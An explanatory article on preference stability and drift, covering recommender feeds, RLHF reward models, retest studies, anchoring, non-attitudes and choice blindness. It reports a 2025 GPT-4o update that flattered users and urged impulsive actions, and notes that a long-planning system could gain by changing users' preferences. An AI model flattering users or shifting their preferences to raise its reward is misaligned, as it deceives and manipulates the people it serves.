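# Preference stability and preference drift under optimisation and recommendation

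## What a preference is and what optimising one involves

A preference is a ranking of one option over another by a person or other agent. It is stable if the agent keeps the same ranking over time, and preference drift is any change in it, whatever the cause. For sixty years, behavioural scientists have been finding that people's stated preferences are less stable than they appear. This has become a practical concern because software now constantly acts on people's preferences. Recommender systems select and order content or products for each user, and developers train AI assistants on people's judgments of the assistants' answers. Developers of both mostly treat preferences as fixed things inside people that they only have to measure.

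### Rankings, numbers and choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to an agent and compares one thing with another. "Hanna prefers a long report to a written summary" expresses a preference, but "Hanna likes long news reports" does not because it makes no comparison.

Suppose Hanna ranks a long news report first, a short written summary second and a sensational video clip third. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because only the order matters. For such numbers to exist, the ranking has to be complete (she can compare any two options, if only to call them equal) and transitive (if she prefers the report to the summary and the summary to the clip, she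 also prefers the report to the clip). Real people's preferences often don't meet these conditions. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), doubt that someone picking a film on a streaming service has a ranking of the whole catalogue.

A preference order is also not enough for a machine that adds scores or averages over uncertain outcomes, because those calculations depend on how much better one option is than another. The classic way to measure this is to offer gambles. Suppose Hanna would trade a guaranteed summary for a gamble between the report and the clip only if the chance of getting the report were at least 90%. The summary's value to her is then nine tenths of the way from the clip's to the report's. News feeds don't offer their users such gambles, so their scores have to come from somewhere else.

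Hanna's stated preference is the one she reports when asked, and her revealed preference is the one an observer infers from her choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, one option is at least as good as another if the agent ever picks it when the other is available. Most economists have not followed Samuelson that far, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests why. A dinner guest who can take the last apple in the bowl or nothing politely takes nothing. If the bowl also contains an orange, the guest takes the apple. The rule implies that the guest is indifferent between an apple and no apple, even though the guest wanted the apple both times.

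Stated preferences can also mislead. Hanna may tell a survey that she prefers long reports because she would like that to be true of her, and then open the clip on the train. Philosophers of economics still disagree about whether her real preference is the one she states, the one her choices show, or neither. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) argues that economics does not need an explicit definition, but studying drift requires being a little more explicit. Strohmaier and Messerli treat preferences as mental states that cause choices. On this view, a click is evidence about a preference, but that evidence can mislead, so an accidental click need not count as a change in preference.

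### The optimisation loop

Optimising for a preference is a cycle. The operator of a system observes answers or choices, fits a model that predicts them, and has the system maximise the model's score. The operator then collects new data from people who have been living with the results, and fits the model again. The score that a learning system maximises in training is its reward function. The procedure relies on the reward function being a fair stand-in for the utility function that describes a person's preferences.

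The social network X has published the code that scores posts for its "For You" feed. According to the documentation from X (2026), a model uses the user's history of engagement (measured use, such as clicks, watch time or return visits) to predict how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on a candidate post, including liking, replying, sharing, lingering on the post, blocking its author and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, makes some adjustments for variety and shows the posts with the highest totals. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights.

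Changing the weights can change which item ranks first, as an example with invented numbers shows. In it, a like counts 1, a share 2 and a block −20. A long report with a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a share and 0.1% of a block scores 0.10 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.12. A clip with chances of 12%, 6% and 0.4% scores 0.12 + 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.16, so the clip ranks first. If a block counts −50 instead, the report scores 0.09 and the clip 0.04, so the report ranks first, although the predictions about the user have not changed. The sizes that were missing from Hanna's ranking come from the platform's weights, not from her.

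YouTube supplements behavioural data by surveying users about videos they have watched, to learn about "satisfaction, not just watch time". But Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that when recommender systems learn by reinforcement, the reward at each step is generally the engagement at that step. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulates a repeating cycle in which the system scores items for each user, recommends the top few, records what users choose and retrains on those choices. Each retrained model therefore learns from choices that the previous model helped to bring about.

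AI assistants go through a similar cycle under the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers usually start by training a language model on examples of good answers. Then they have it write several answers to the same prompt, and annotators pick the better one. From these picks the developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts human judgments and then serves as the reward function. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards r:

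P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If annotators pick A three times out of four, the fitted reward gap is about 1.1. The gap is the same whether each annotator picks A 75% of the time or three quarters of them always pick A and the rest always pick B. In the last stage, the developers adjust the language model to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

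In production, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rarely has an end point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) models it as a series of rounds. In each round, annotators compare an answer from the current model with one from a fixed reference model, and developers refit the reward model to the results. Because one of the two answers comes from the current model, the model being trained helps determine which comparisons people see.

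A news feed collects its data from the same people who scroll through the result, while the hired annotators who rate an assistant may hardly use it. This difference shrinks once developers train on feedback from users. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a further reward signal. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but after release it flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concludes that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's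 use of ChatGPT evolves over time.

### Three assumptions about the person

The loop works as claimed if the preference exists before anyone measures it, it stays fixed, and the system does not affect it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, challenge the first of these. Annotators have to rate whatever they are shown, even a generic greeting that gives them no reason to prefer one response to another. When they have no view on the matter, their rating is a non-attitude, but the reward model still fits a number to it. They think that where one response is clearly better, most annotators probably do have a preference and the comparison probably captures it. They worry about harmfulness, political neutrality and emotional support, where developers most want to know what people value and people are least likely to have a settled view.

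The other two assumptions are easiest to see in notation. A standard reward function scores an action in a situation, without reference to the date or the condition of the person whose preferences it represents. Carroll and colleagues add a symbol, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. They let θ change from one step to the next, partly in response to what the system does. Ordinary practice is the special case in which θ stays constant.

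The third assumption, that the system leaves preferences alone, is worth stating separately, even though a fixed preference already satisfies it, because preferences that change on their own need a different remedy from preferences the system changes. If Hanna's tastes change with age, independently of the feed, fresh data will keep the model up to date. If the feed is changing her tastes, fresh data will describe a person it has already altered. The predictions will keep improving, but their accuracy doesn't show that she wanted the change. A system that plans far enough ahead can even gain by causing it. Assuming static preferences is a sensible shortcut for picking tonight's film, but it gets worse the longer the system runs and the more of a person's day it fills.

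### One change, four explanations

In January, Hanna opens the long report 7 times out of 10 and the clip 3 times. In June, the proportions are reversed. Has her preference changed?

The first thing to check is which items Hanna could choose from. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* simulates users who, when choosing on their own, pick only from items they are aware of, and real users can hardly do otherwise. If the feed has stopped showing long reports, Hanna's record will fill up with clips whatever she prefers. We will therefore assume that she had both in front of her for all twenty choices, which leaves four explanations.

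The change may be random error. If Hanna has no preference and in effect tosses a coin each time, ten tosses in January and ten in June will show a swing of at least this size towards clips about 6% of the time. On a platform with a million such users, about 58,000 would seem to have switched. More data help here, because a coin will practically never go from 70 in 100 to 30 in 100.

A user's preference may be constructed, meaning that she forms it while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. Perhaps the June version of the app plays clips automatically at the top of the screen and lists reports in small grey type underneath. She wants the clip on that screen but would want the report on the old one, and she had no settled ranking before she looked at either. Collecting more choices from the June screen would not correct for this, because the layout biases them all in the same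 direction. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) similarly argues that aggregation in RLHF can deal with random noise but not with the structured errors that framing and context produce.

Hanna may also have learned something. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a person who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until they hear that the left one is the winner. They wanted the winning ticket all along, and only the preference they derived from that want has changed. Hanna still wants accurate news, but she may have come to believe that the long reports are rewritten agency copy and that the clips come from reporters on the scene. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in everyday use. Eight people rated their conversations with AI chatbots for two weeks, and they reconsidered 71 of the 182 ratings after a related event,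 such as a booking confirmation. When their trust in an answer changed, it mostly fell, and they attributed this more to checking sources and revisiting their options than to the passing of time. Eight people are too few to show how common such revisions are, but collecting only the initial ratings would have missed all of them.

Finally, her taste may have changed. She knows the same things she knew in January, but she now enjoys the speed and shock of the clips for their own sake. Strohmaier and Messerli call this a change in a fundamental preference, meaning one that none of her other preferences justifies. Some economists have argued that such tastes never really change.

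A click log from the June app is consistent with all four explanations. Three tests would distinguish between them, as long as Hanna has both kinds of item to choose from each time.

| Explanation | Many more choices on the June screen | January screen restored | New belief corrected, June screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | No steady lean to clips | No steady lean to clips | No steady lean to clips |
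| Constructed preference | Clips | Reports | Clips |
| New information | Clips | Clips | Reports |
| Changed taste | Clips | Clips | Clips |

If what Hanna learned is true, nobody should talk her out of it. Instead, someone could tell the same thing to a similar reader who has not been watching clips and see whether that reader switches too.

Changed taste is diagnosed only when the other tests have failed, so a belief that nobody thought to correct will look like a new taste. Information and taste can also be hard to separate, because information can change taste itself. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses all interest in company after a letter brings news of a death. The news is not a reason to like parties less, but it has changed the person, and the old liking might not come back even if the news proved false.

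None of these tests can identify what caused the change. Even without a feed, Hanna might have drifted towards clips because of a new job or a tiring year. The induced shift is the part of the drift that the system's actions cause. Measuring it requires a comparison with the inaction baseline, which is how her preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. Nobody can observe this baseline for Hanna. An experimenter can approximate it with similar users who get a different feed, but even then needs to know how much people's answers vary when nothing has happened to them.

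## How much preferences vary when people are asked again

Asking the same people the same question twice is the simplest way to learn how much answers vary on their own. This measures test-retest stability, the extent to which a person gives the same answer both times. With only one repetition, however, researchers can't separate real change from random error.

### Separating error from change

Suppose Hanna always prefers the long report to the clip, but 10% of the time she picks the clip by mistake. If she is asked twice, her answers disagree when exactly one is a mistake. The chance of a mistake followed by a correct answer is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and the reverse order is equally likely, so her answers disagree 18% of the time even though her preference never changes.

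Shopping records can also make fixed tastes look changeable. Bae (2026), in *MEMOIR*, compared the product categories that Amazon users reviewed in adjacent months, on a scale where 0 means an identical mix and 1 means no overlap. The average was 0.795, which Bae takes as evidence that nearly everyone's preferences are evolving. But a shopper with fixed tastes who buys one item a month, at random from five equally liked categories, would score 0.8 on average. Some of these users had only five recorded interactions, so much of the apparent drift may come from having little data on each person.

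When answers lie on a scale, researchers usually report the correlation between the first round and the second. A correlation of 1 means that the first answers predict the second perfectly, and 0 means that they don't help at all. The correlation measures people's positions relative to each other, so if a recession made everyone more cautious by the same amount, it would still be 1. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, notes that psychologists use "stability" in this rank-order sense, while standard economic theory assumes that the preference itself doesn't change.

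Random error pulls correlations towards zero. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in people's scores that is not random error, and anyone who knows the reliabilities of both measurements can correct for them:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability 1 × reliability 2)

If the observed correlation is 0.60 and both reliabilities are 0.80, the true correlation is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The correction can give impossible values when measurement is poor. With reliabilities of 0.25, an observed correlation of 0.30 would become 1.2. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, repeat earlier advice to use the correction only when both reliabilities are at least 0.7.

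The reliabilities have to come from somewhere, and two rounds of answers are not enough to supply them. A correlation of 0.70 fits a fixed preference that researchers measured badly, and it fits a changing one that they measured perfectly. A third round helps, because random error does its damage at once while change accumulates. Let R be the reliability and s the correlation between people's underlying preferences in one year and the next. If the errors are independent and change proceeds at a steady rate, then:

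one-year correlation = R × s

two-year correlation = R × s²

Dividing the two-year correlation by the one-year correlation gives s. Suppose the correlation is 0.70 after one year and 0.68 after two. Then s is 0.68 / 0.70 = 0.97 and R is 0.72, so the preference is nearly fixed and the measure is noisy. If the measure had no error, the correlation would have dropped to 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 after two years.

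*The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences* (Salamanca, 2018) applied a version of this method to up to fifteen years of answers from a Dutch household survey. Respondents rated their agreement with six statements about financial risk and ten about planning for the future. Correcting for error raised the year-to-year persistence of risk aversion from 0.70 to 0.97 and that of patience from 0.65 to 0.98. Error accounted for about 30% of the variation in measured risk aversion and 36% in measured patience. For risk aversion, the uncorrected figure implies a correlation of 0.17 over five years, compared with 0.84 for the corrected figure. Formal tests still rejected perfect stability for risk aversion and gave mixed results for patience, but both changed very slowly.

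The method depends on errors being independent from year to year. If someone makes the same mistake every year when reading a statement about borrowing to invest, their answers will look perfectly stable, and the method will count the misreading as part of their preference.

### Choosing between kidney patients

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, gave participants the same pairwise choices more than once. RLHF also uses pairwise choices, so this study is closer than a household survey to the data that developers use to train AI systems. Participants saw two hypothetical patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight characteristics, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes.

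Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes, and sessions were 45 hours apart on average. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the characteristics and the side on which each patient appeared, so that people would not recognise the repeats. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 of those completed all five.

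For each repeated comparison, the researchers counted how often a person chose against the patient they usually picked. On average, this happened in 6% to 20% of answers, depending on the comparison. People were most consistent when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the trade-offs were more even.

These percentages are comparable to Hanna's 10% error rate, not to the 18% of the time that her answers disagree. If everyone strayed equally often, two answers from the same person would disagree about 11% of the time on the steadiest comparison and 32% on the least steady. Someone who tossed a coin every time would seem to stray from their "usual" choice only 34% to 38% of the time, because over the six to ten times that a comparison came up, they would have a usual choice by luck. A rate of 20% is therefore more than halfway to the rate for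 coin tossing.

People's answers were less consistent when the options were close by their own standards and when they took more characteristics into account. Answers were also slightly less stable when people deliberated longer. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is therefore not just random noise. That may be right, but these patterns don't show that anyone's preference changed. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person with a weak but fixed preference for one option will pick the other fairly often, so close comparisons should produce more reversals even if preferences never change.

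The better evidence of change comes from all 60 comparisons. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, used it to predict choices in 10,000 random comparisons, and measured how often each person's models from different sessions agreed, beyond chance. Models fitted to so few answers will disagree somewhat even if the person stays the same, but that disagreement should not grow with time. Here it grew, which suggests that some people's rules shifted within about a week. But the correlation between agreement and the time between sessions was only −0.12, so elapsed time explains very little of the disagreement.

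The participants also differed in how their preferences changed. Of the 404, 196 gave relatively steady answers to the repeated comparisons and tended to simplify their rule, putting more and more weight on the characteristic that mattered most to them. One of them might start by weighing dependants, drinking and waiting time, and end up looking mainly at the years of life gained. Another 153 were erratic. They contradicted themselves on the repeated comparisons, kept using many characteristics, and weighted them differently from one session to the next. The remaining 55 also contradicted themselves, but their overall rule stayed much the same, and they spent longer on each choice than the erratic group did.

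Keswani and colleagues could not tell from choices alone why some people simplified and others were erratic, so it is unclear whether an AI system should follow the simplifiers' latest answers and average out the erratic ones. The simplifiers may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have got tired and started taking shortcuts, in which case their early answers are the better guide. The erratic people may have been inattentive, may not yet have formed a view, or may have been judging each case on its own merits. The researchers recommend also collecting people's reasons, though these have problems too. In questions at the end of the study, the people with the steadiest choices seemed to rate more characteristics as important than their choices reflected.

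Models also predicted the answers of less stable people less accurately. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the erratic group than for the 147 people who were steadiest on both measures. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model did worse than the individual networks for every group. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict a random slip. Even a perfect model of Hanna's preference would be wrong about 10% of her choices. But the erratic group's error rate also rose with the number of comparisons since training, clearly so in three of four tests, whereas random slips alone would have kept it flat.

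All of this happened within days, among members of the public making hypothetical decisions. Transplant doctors might answer more consistently, and real changes in preference would be more likely over months or years.

### Risk, time and social preferences over months and years

Economists have repeated their measurements over much longer periods. They mostly study risk preferences (how much uncertainty people will accept for a chance of a larger gain), time preferences (how much they will give up to have something sooner) and social preferences (how they weigh other people's gains against their own).

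Chuang and Schechter (2015), in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, collected the results of earlier retests, which ran from days to six years. Among studies with at least 100 participants, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 for risk and from 0.09 to 0.68 for time. The only study of social preferences that large followed 196 people in Vietnam for six years and found correlations of 0.12 to 0.28.

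Chuang and Schechter did not find lower correlations in longer studies, which suggests that much of the instability comes from error rather than from preferences drifting quickly. The comparison is rough, because the studies differed in many other ways. Chuang and Schechter also suspect that the published correlations are too high, because researchers who find no correlation often don't publish the result.

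Chuang and Schechter's own data came from villages in Paraguay that researchers visited several times between 2002 and 2010. People's answers to survey questions, such as what share of their neighbours they trusted, were quite stable. Their choices in economic experiments were not, and for risk the correlation between visits was close to zero. Illness, theft and changes in income did not explain the difference. But the tasks had changed. In 2002 people bet real money on a die, and in later years they made a hypothetical choice between a sure sum and a lottery. Half the participants had no more than five years of schooling, and Chuang and Schechter think the experiments may have been harder to follow than the survey. On the other hand, the people researchers could still find years later were probably the most settled in the villages, so a complete sample might have looked even less stable.

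The gap between what people say and what they do in experiments also appears in richer countries. Frey and colleagues gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin, and retested 109 of them six months later. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed 358 measures from 33 long-running panels with 579,114 respondents, using a model that separates error from change.

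| Kind of measure | Six-month retest correlation (Frey and colleagues) | Reliability after separating out change (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reported frequency of risky activities | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Choices in lotteries and similar tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |

Bagaïni and colleagues found broadly similar patterns of change for all three kinds of measure. Lottery choices therefore look less stable mainly because they contain more error, not because the underlying preference changes faster. Reliability varied widely around the averages, especially for reported behaviour, where it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. Stability also varied with age, and self-rated willingness to take risks was most stable in middle age.

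This is a problem for the view that people's choices reveal what they really want and that what they say is poor evidence of it. People's answers could be stable because they keep repeating the same flattering description of themselves, but Frey and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the stability. They point to research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which people's self-ratings correlated at about 0.5 with ratings by people who knew them, while behavioural tasks correlated at only about 0.1.

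Different measures of risk preference also barely agree with each other. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 across all the pairs they examined, and poor reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed. A person can be stable on each of several measures and still have no single appetite for risk that all of them capture. When Frey and colleagues extracted a score for what their measures had in common, scores taken six months apart correlated at 0.85, but they reflected almost nothing of people's choices in the behavioural tasks. Combining several lottery tasks into one score did not improve stability much, which suggests that something temporary influenced people's choices in all the tasks on the day of testing.

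Behavioural tasks sometimes give consistent results when repeated. *Measuring time and risk preferences* reports high reliability and remarkable stability for two choice tasks, but the results were related mostly to people's financial decisions and hardly at all to their other important decisions.

The near-perfect stability in the Dutch survey may not hold everywhere either. In *Time-stability of risk preferences*, Salamanca, Cardak and colleagues (2023) used eight large representative datasets and again allowed for measurement error. They found that risk preferences were very stable in developed countries, except among low-income people in the United States, but unstable in developing countries. Since the method removes random error, confusion about the questions should not be the main reason for this instability.

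Hardship is an obvious possible cause of changes in preferences, but the findings on it conflict. In Chuang and Schechter's review, five studies found that natural disasters made people more averse to risk, six found that they made people less averse, and two found no effect or no consistent one. Most of these researchers had no measurements from before the disaster and struggled to find comparable people who had escaped it.

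Schildberg-Hörisch concludes that risk preferences are persistent and moderately stable, but not stable enough to justify economists' assumption that they are fixed. She suggests treating each person's preference as a distribution. Its average moves with age and sometimes after a shock, and stress or emotion can push the person away from that average on a given day. This seems to describe the evidence better than either a fixed number or a preference made up each time. On this view, even a careful answer is a single draw from the distribution.

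### People's forecasts of their own change

Asking people how much they expect to change would be much cheaper than retesting them after ten years, but they may underestimate it. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson described an "end-of-history illusion", in which people of all ages believe that they have changed a lot in the past but will change little from now on.

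Their six studies involved more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants reported how much they had changed over the past decade, and others predicted how much they would change over the next one. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the recollections of 40-year-olds. The predicted changes were consistently smaller than the remembered ones. This held for personality, values, and preferences such as favourite food and music. The researchers included preferences because people should remember them more accurately than their old personality.

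Critics object that the studies compared people of different ages instead of following the same people for ten years, and that people remember their former selves unreliably. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, accurate predictions of future change will look too low. The researchers partly addressed this for personality by comparing their results with changes measured in an earlier sample. They concluded that poor prediction explained at least part of the gap between remembered and predicted change.

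Another objection is that people can predict no change without being under an illusion. Someone who expects to become either more or less outgoing, but has no idea which, should predict no change, because that is the best single guess. The same can be true of yes-or-no questions. If everyone has a 40% chance of acquiring a new favourite food within ten years, "no change" is each person's best guess, yet about 40% of them will be wrong. A better test would ask people how likely they think a change is, then ask the same people again ten years later what they prefer.

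## How the question shapes the preference it records

Retesting misses any influence that is the same every time, such as the form of the question. Detecting such an influence requires asking the same people in a different way. Psychologists have done this for decades, and researchers have recently begun to do it with the ratings that developers use to train AI systems.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

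Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked students about pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. Each pair had a safe bet, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. These two bets pay $3.95 and $3.94 on average. The students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. A student who prefers the safe bet should also put the higher price on it.

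Most of them did the opposite. In the first experiment, the students chose the safe bet about half the time, then priced the long shot higher in 83% of those cases. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. Indifference doesn't explain this, because students who reversed and students who didn't had rated their original preferences equally strong. The table gives each kind of reversal as a share of all answers.

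| Experiment | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary bets, selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 66 students, imaginary bets, buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 students, bets played for money, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% |

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, but not far enough. The $4 bet needs hardly any adjustment, while the $16 bet needs a lot. In the first experiment, students priced the long shots $3.56 above their average payoff and the safe bets 7 cents below theirs. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In the second experiment, the size of the possible win affected only prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only choices.

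Could these simply be careless mistakes? Suppose that people truly prefer the safe bet in a share p of cases, and that they make mistakes at rate r when choosing and at rate s when pricing. Then:

(share of reversals in the left column) − (share in the right column) = (2p − 1)(s − r)

If true preferences are evenly split, p is 0.5 and the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. An uneven split allows some difference, but p must also fit the other results. When Lichtenstein and Slovic solved for p, the three experiments required p × (1 − p) to equal 0.295, 0.315 and 0.270, which is impossible because the product can't exceed 0.25. They then used the closest possible value, p = 0.5, and in all three experiments the gap between the two kinds of reversal was far too large to be chance.

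A retest would not have revealed the problem. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one student who chose the safe bet over the long shot all three times. He also priced each bet three times, putting the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His choices and his prices each ranked the bets consistently, but in opposite orders.

After the third experiment, the researchers pressed 11 of the 14 students to resolve their contradictions. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after seeing how a trader could exploit them. The trader could sell them the long shot at the high price they had set, swap it for the safe bet they preferred, buy that back at the low price they had set, and start again. The other two refused to change anything and insisted that both answers reflected how they felt. In *Response-Induced Reversals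 of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same kind of reversal among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

### Arbitrary prices and orderly rankings

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) used a number unrelated to the products being priced, whereas the dollar amount in a bet might reasonably influence the bet's price. They showed 55 business students six items worth about $70 on average, including wines, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price and said whether they would buy each item at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay for each item, knowing they might have to buy something.

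Students whose numbers were in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the lowest fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a rare wine above an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a wide range of acceptable prices. Someone who would pay anything from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine may happen to accept $25, and must then value the rare wine at more than that. An observer who saw only the later answers would think the person had already known how much the wines were worth to them.

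The students may not have known much about keyboards, so in further experiments participants priced something they had experienced in full, a nasty noise played through headphones. The researchers first asked whether they would hear it again for a set sum, either 10 or 50 cents, and then asked for the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. People who had first considered 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, and those who had first considered 10 cents wanted 40. The gap didn't close over nine rounds. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, in similar proportions.

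The first number also had more influence than later ones. In another experiment, participants considered 10, 50 and 90 cents, each for a different noise, either in that order or in reverse. For the last noise, people who began at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, although they had just considered 90. People who began at 90 cents and ended at 10 asked for 63.

But the starting number made no detectable difference when people ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. So their preference, in the sense of a ranking, seems to have been unaffected. The size of the number they gave was arbitrary, and that size is what an optimiser adds up.

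The threefold difference for the keyboard is probably larger than a random number usually produces. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* describes the replications for product prices as inconsistent and mentions a failed direct replication of this study. *Anchoring in Economics* pooled 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies reported. *50 Years of Anchoring*, which covers judgments of all kinds, found a large effect overall that shrinks or disappears when the starting number is random.

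### Answers from people with no opinion

Someone who can't price a keyboard may still know that they want it more than a trackball. On other questions, people may have no ranking at all. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse (1964) drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. So many people changed sides and changed back that Converse proposed that some respondents had a fixed opinion and the rest answered at random, giving what are known as non-attitudes.

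This model can be tested with three interviews. If it is right, anyone who changed their answer between the first two was guessing, so their second answer should not help predict their third. People who gave the same answer twice include both those who hold an opinion and those who guessed the same way by chance, so their answers should partly predict the third. The model fitted the question on power and housing almost perfectly. The fit was close for the other questions, where a little real change in opinion could explain the difference.

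An invented example shows how the model works and where it is weak. If 20 out of 100 people have an opinion and the other 80 toss a coin, 40 people switch between the first two interviews and 60 don't. Of those 60, 40 give the same answer a third time: the 20 with an opinion and half of the 40 coin-tossers. But the figures would be the same if all 100 people had a fixed opinion and each gave the wrong answer 28% of the time. A fourth interview would hardly help to tell the two explanations apart, since 30 people would never have switched under Converse's model and 28 under the alternative.

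Repeating a question is therefore not enough to distinguish people with no opinion from people whose opinion the question measures badly. Ghafouri and colleagues list other signs of non-attitudes from survey research. Non-attitudes don't predict what people do or fit with their views on related matters, and the spread of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

The researchers looked for non-attitudes in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI models' replies on a scale up to 100. In 44 cases, the same person had scored the same model's reply to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers sorted these cases into four classes.

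| Class | Cases | Average gap in points | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political statement |

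The examples are convincing, especially the second, since a neutral reply about Kanye West can reasonably seem balanced one day and evasive the next. The percentages are much weaker evidence. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also classified each case partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, which nearly guaranteed that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like would count as non-attitudes. Someone who scored a greeting at 10 and later at 100 may instead have slipped with the mouse.

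### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

Research on choice blindness suggests that asking annotators to explain their choices would catch few empty ones. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly swapped the two and asked people to justify choosing the face they had turned down. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and otherwise gave reasons. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants were just afraid to say something odd was going on.

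In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu repeated the trick with 50 people recruited online, who each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. Immediately after four of these comparisons, Wu presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked why it was better. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none. One participant chose an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as specific and accurate for ranking Lucifer just behind the moon and sun in brightness.

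That participant was not typical. Only 42 of the 200 explanations (21%) clearly drew on the swapped response. Another 69 (35%) described the response the person had originally chosen, and 71 were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". Many participants therefore seem to have remembered some of their original reasons, even though they didn't object to the swap. The 91% is also not an error rate for training data, because participants had recorded their choices before the swap and ordinary annotation software doesn't swap responses. The finding casts doubt on explanations as a check on choices, but not directly on the choices. It is more worrying for the choices that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

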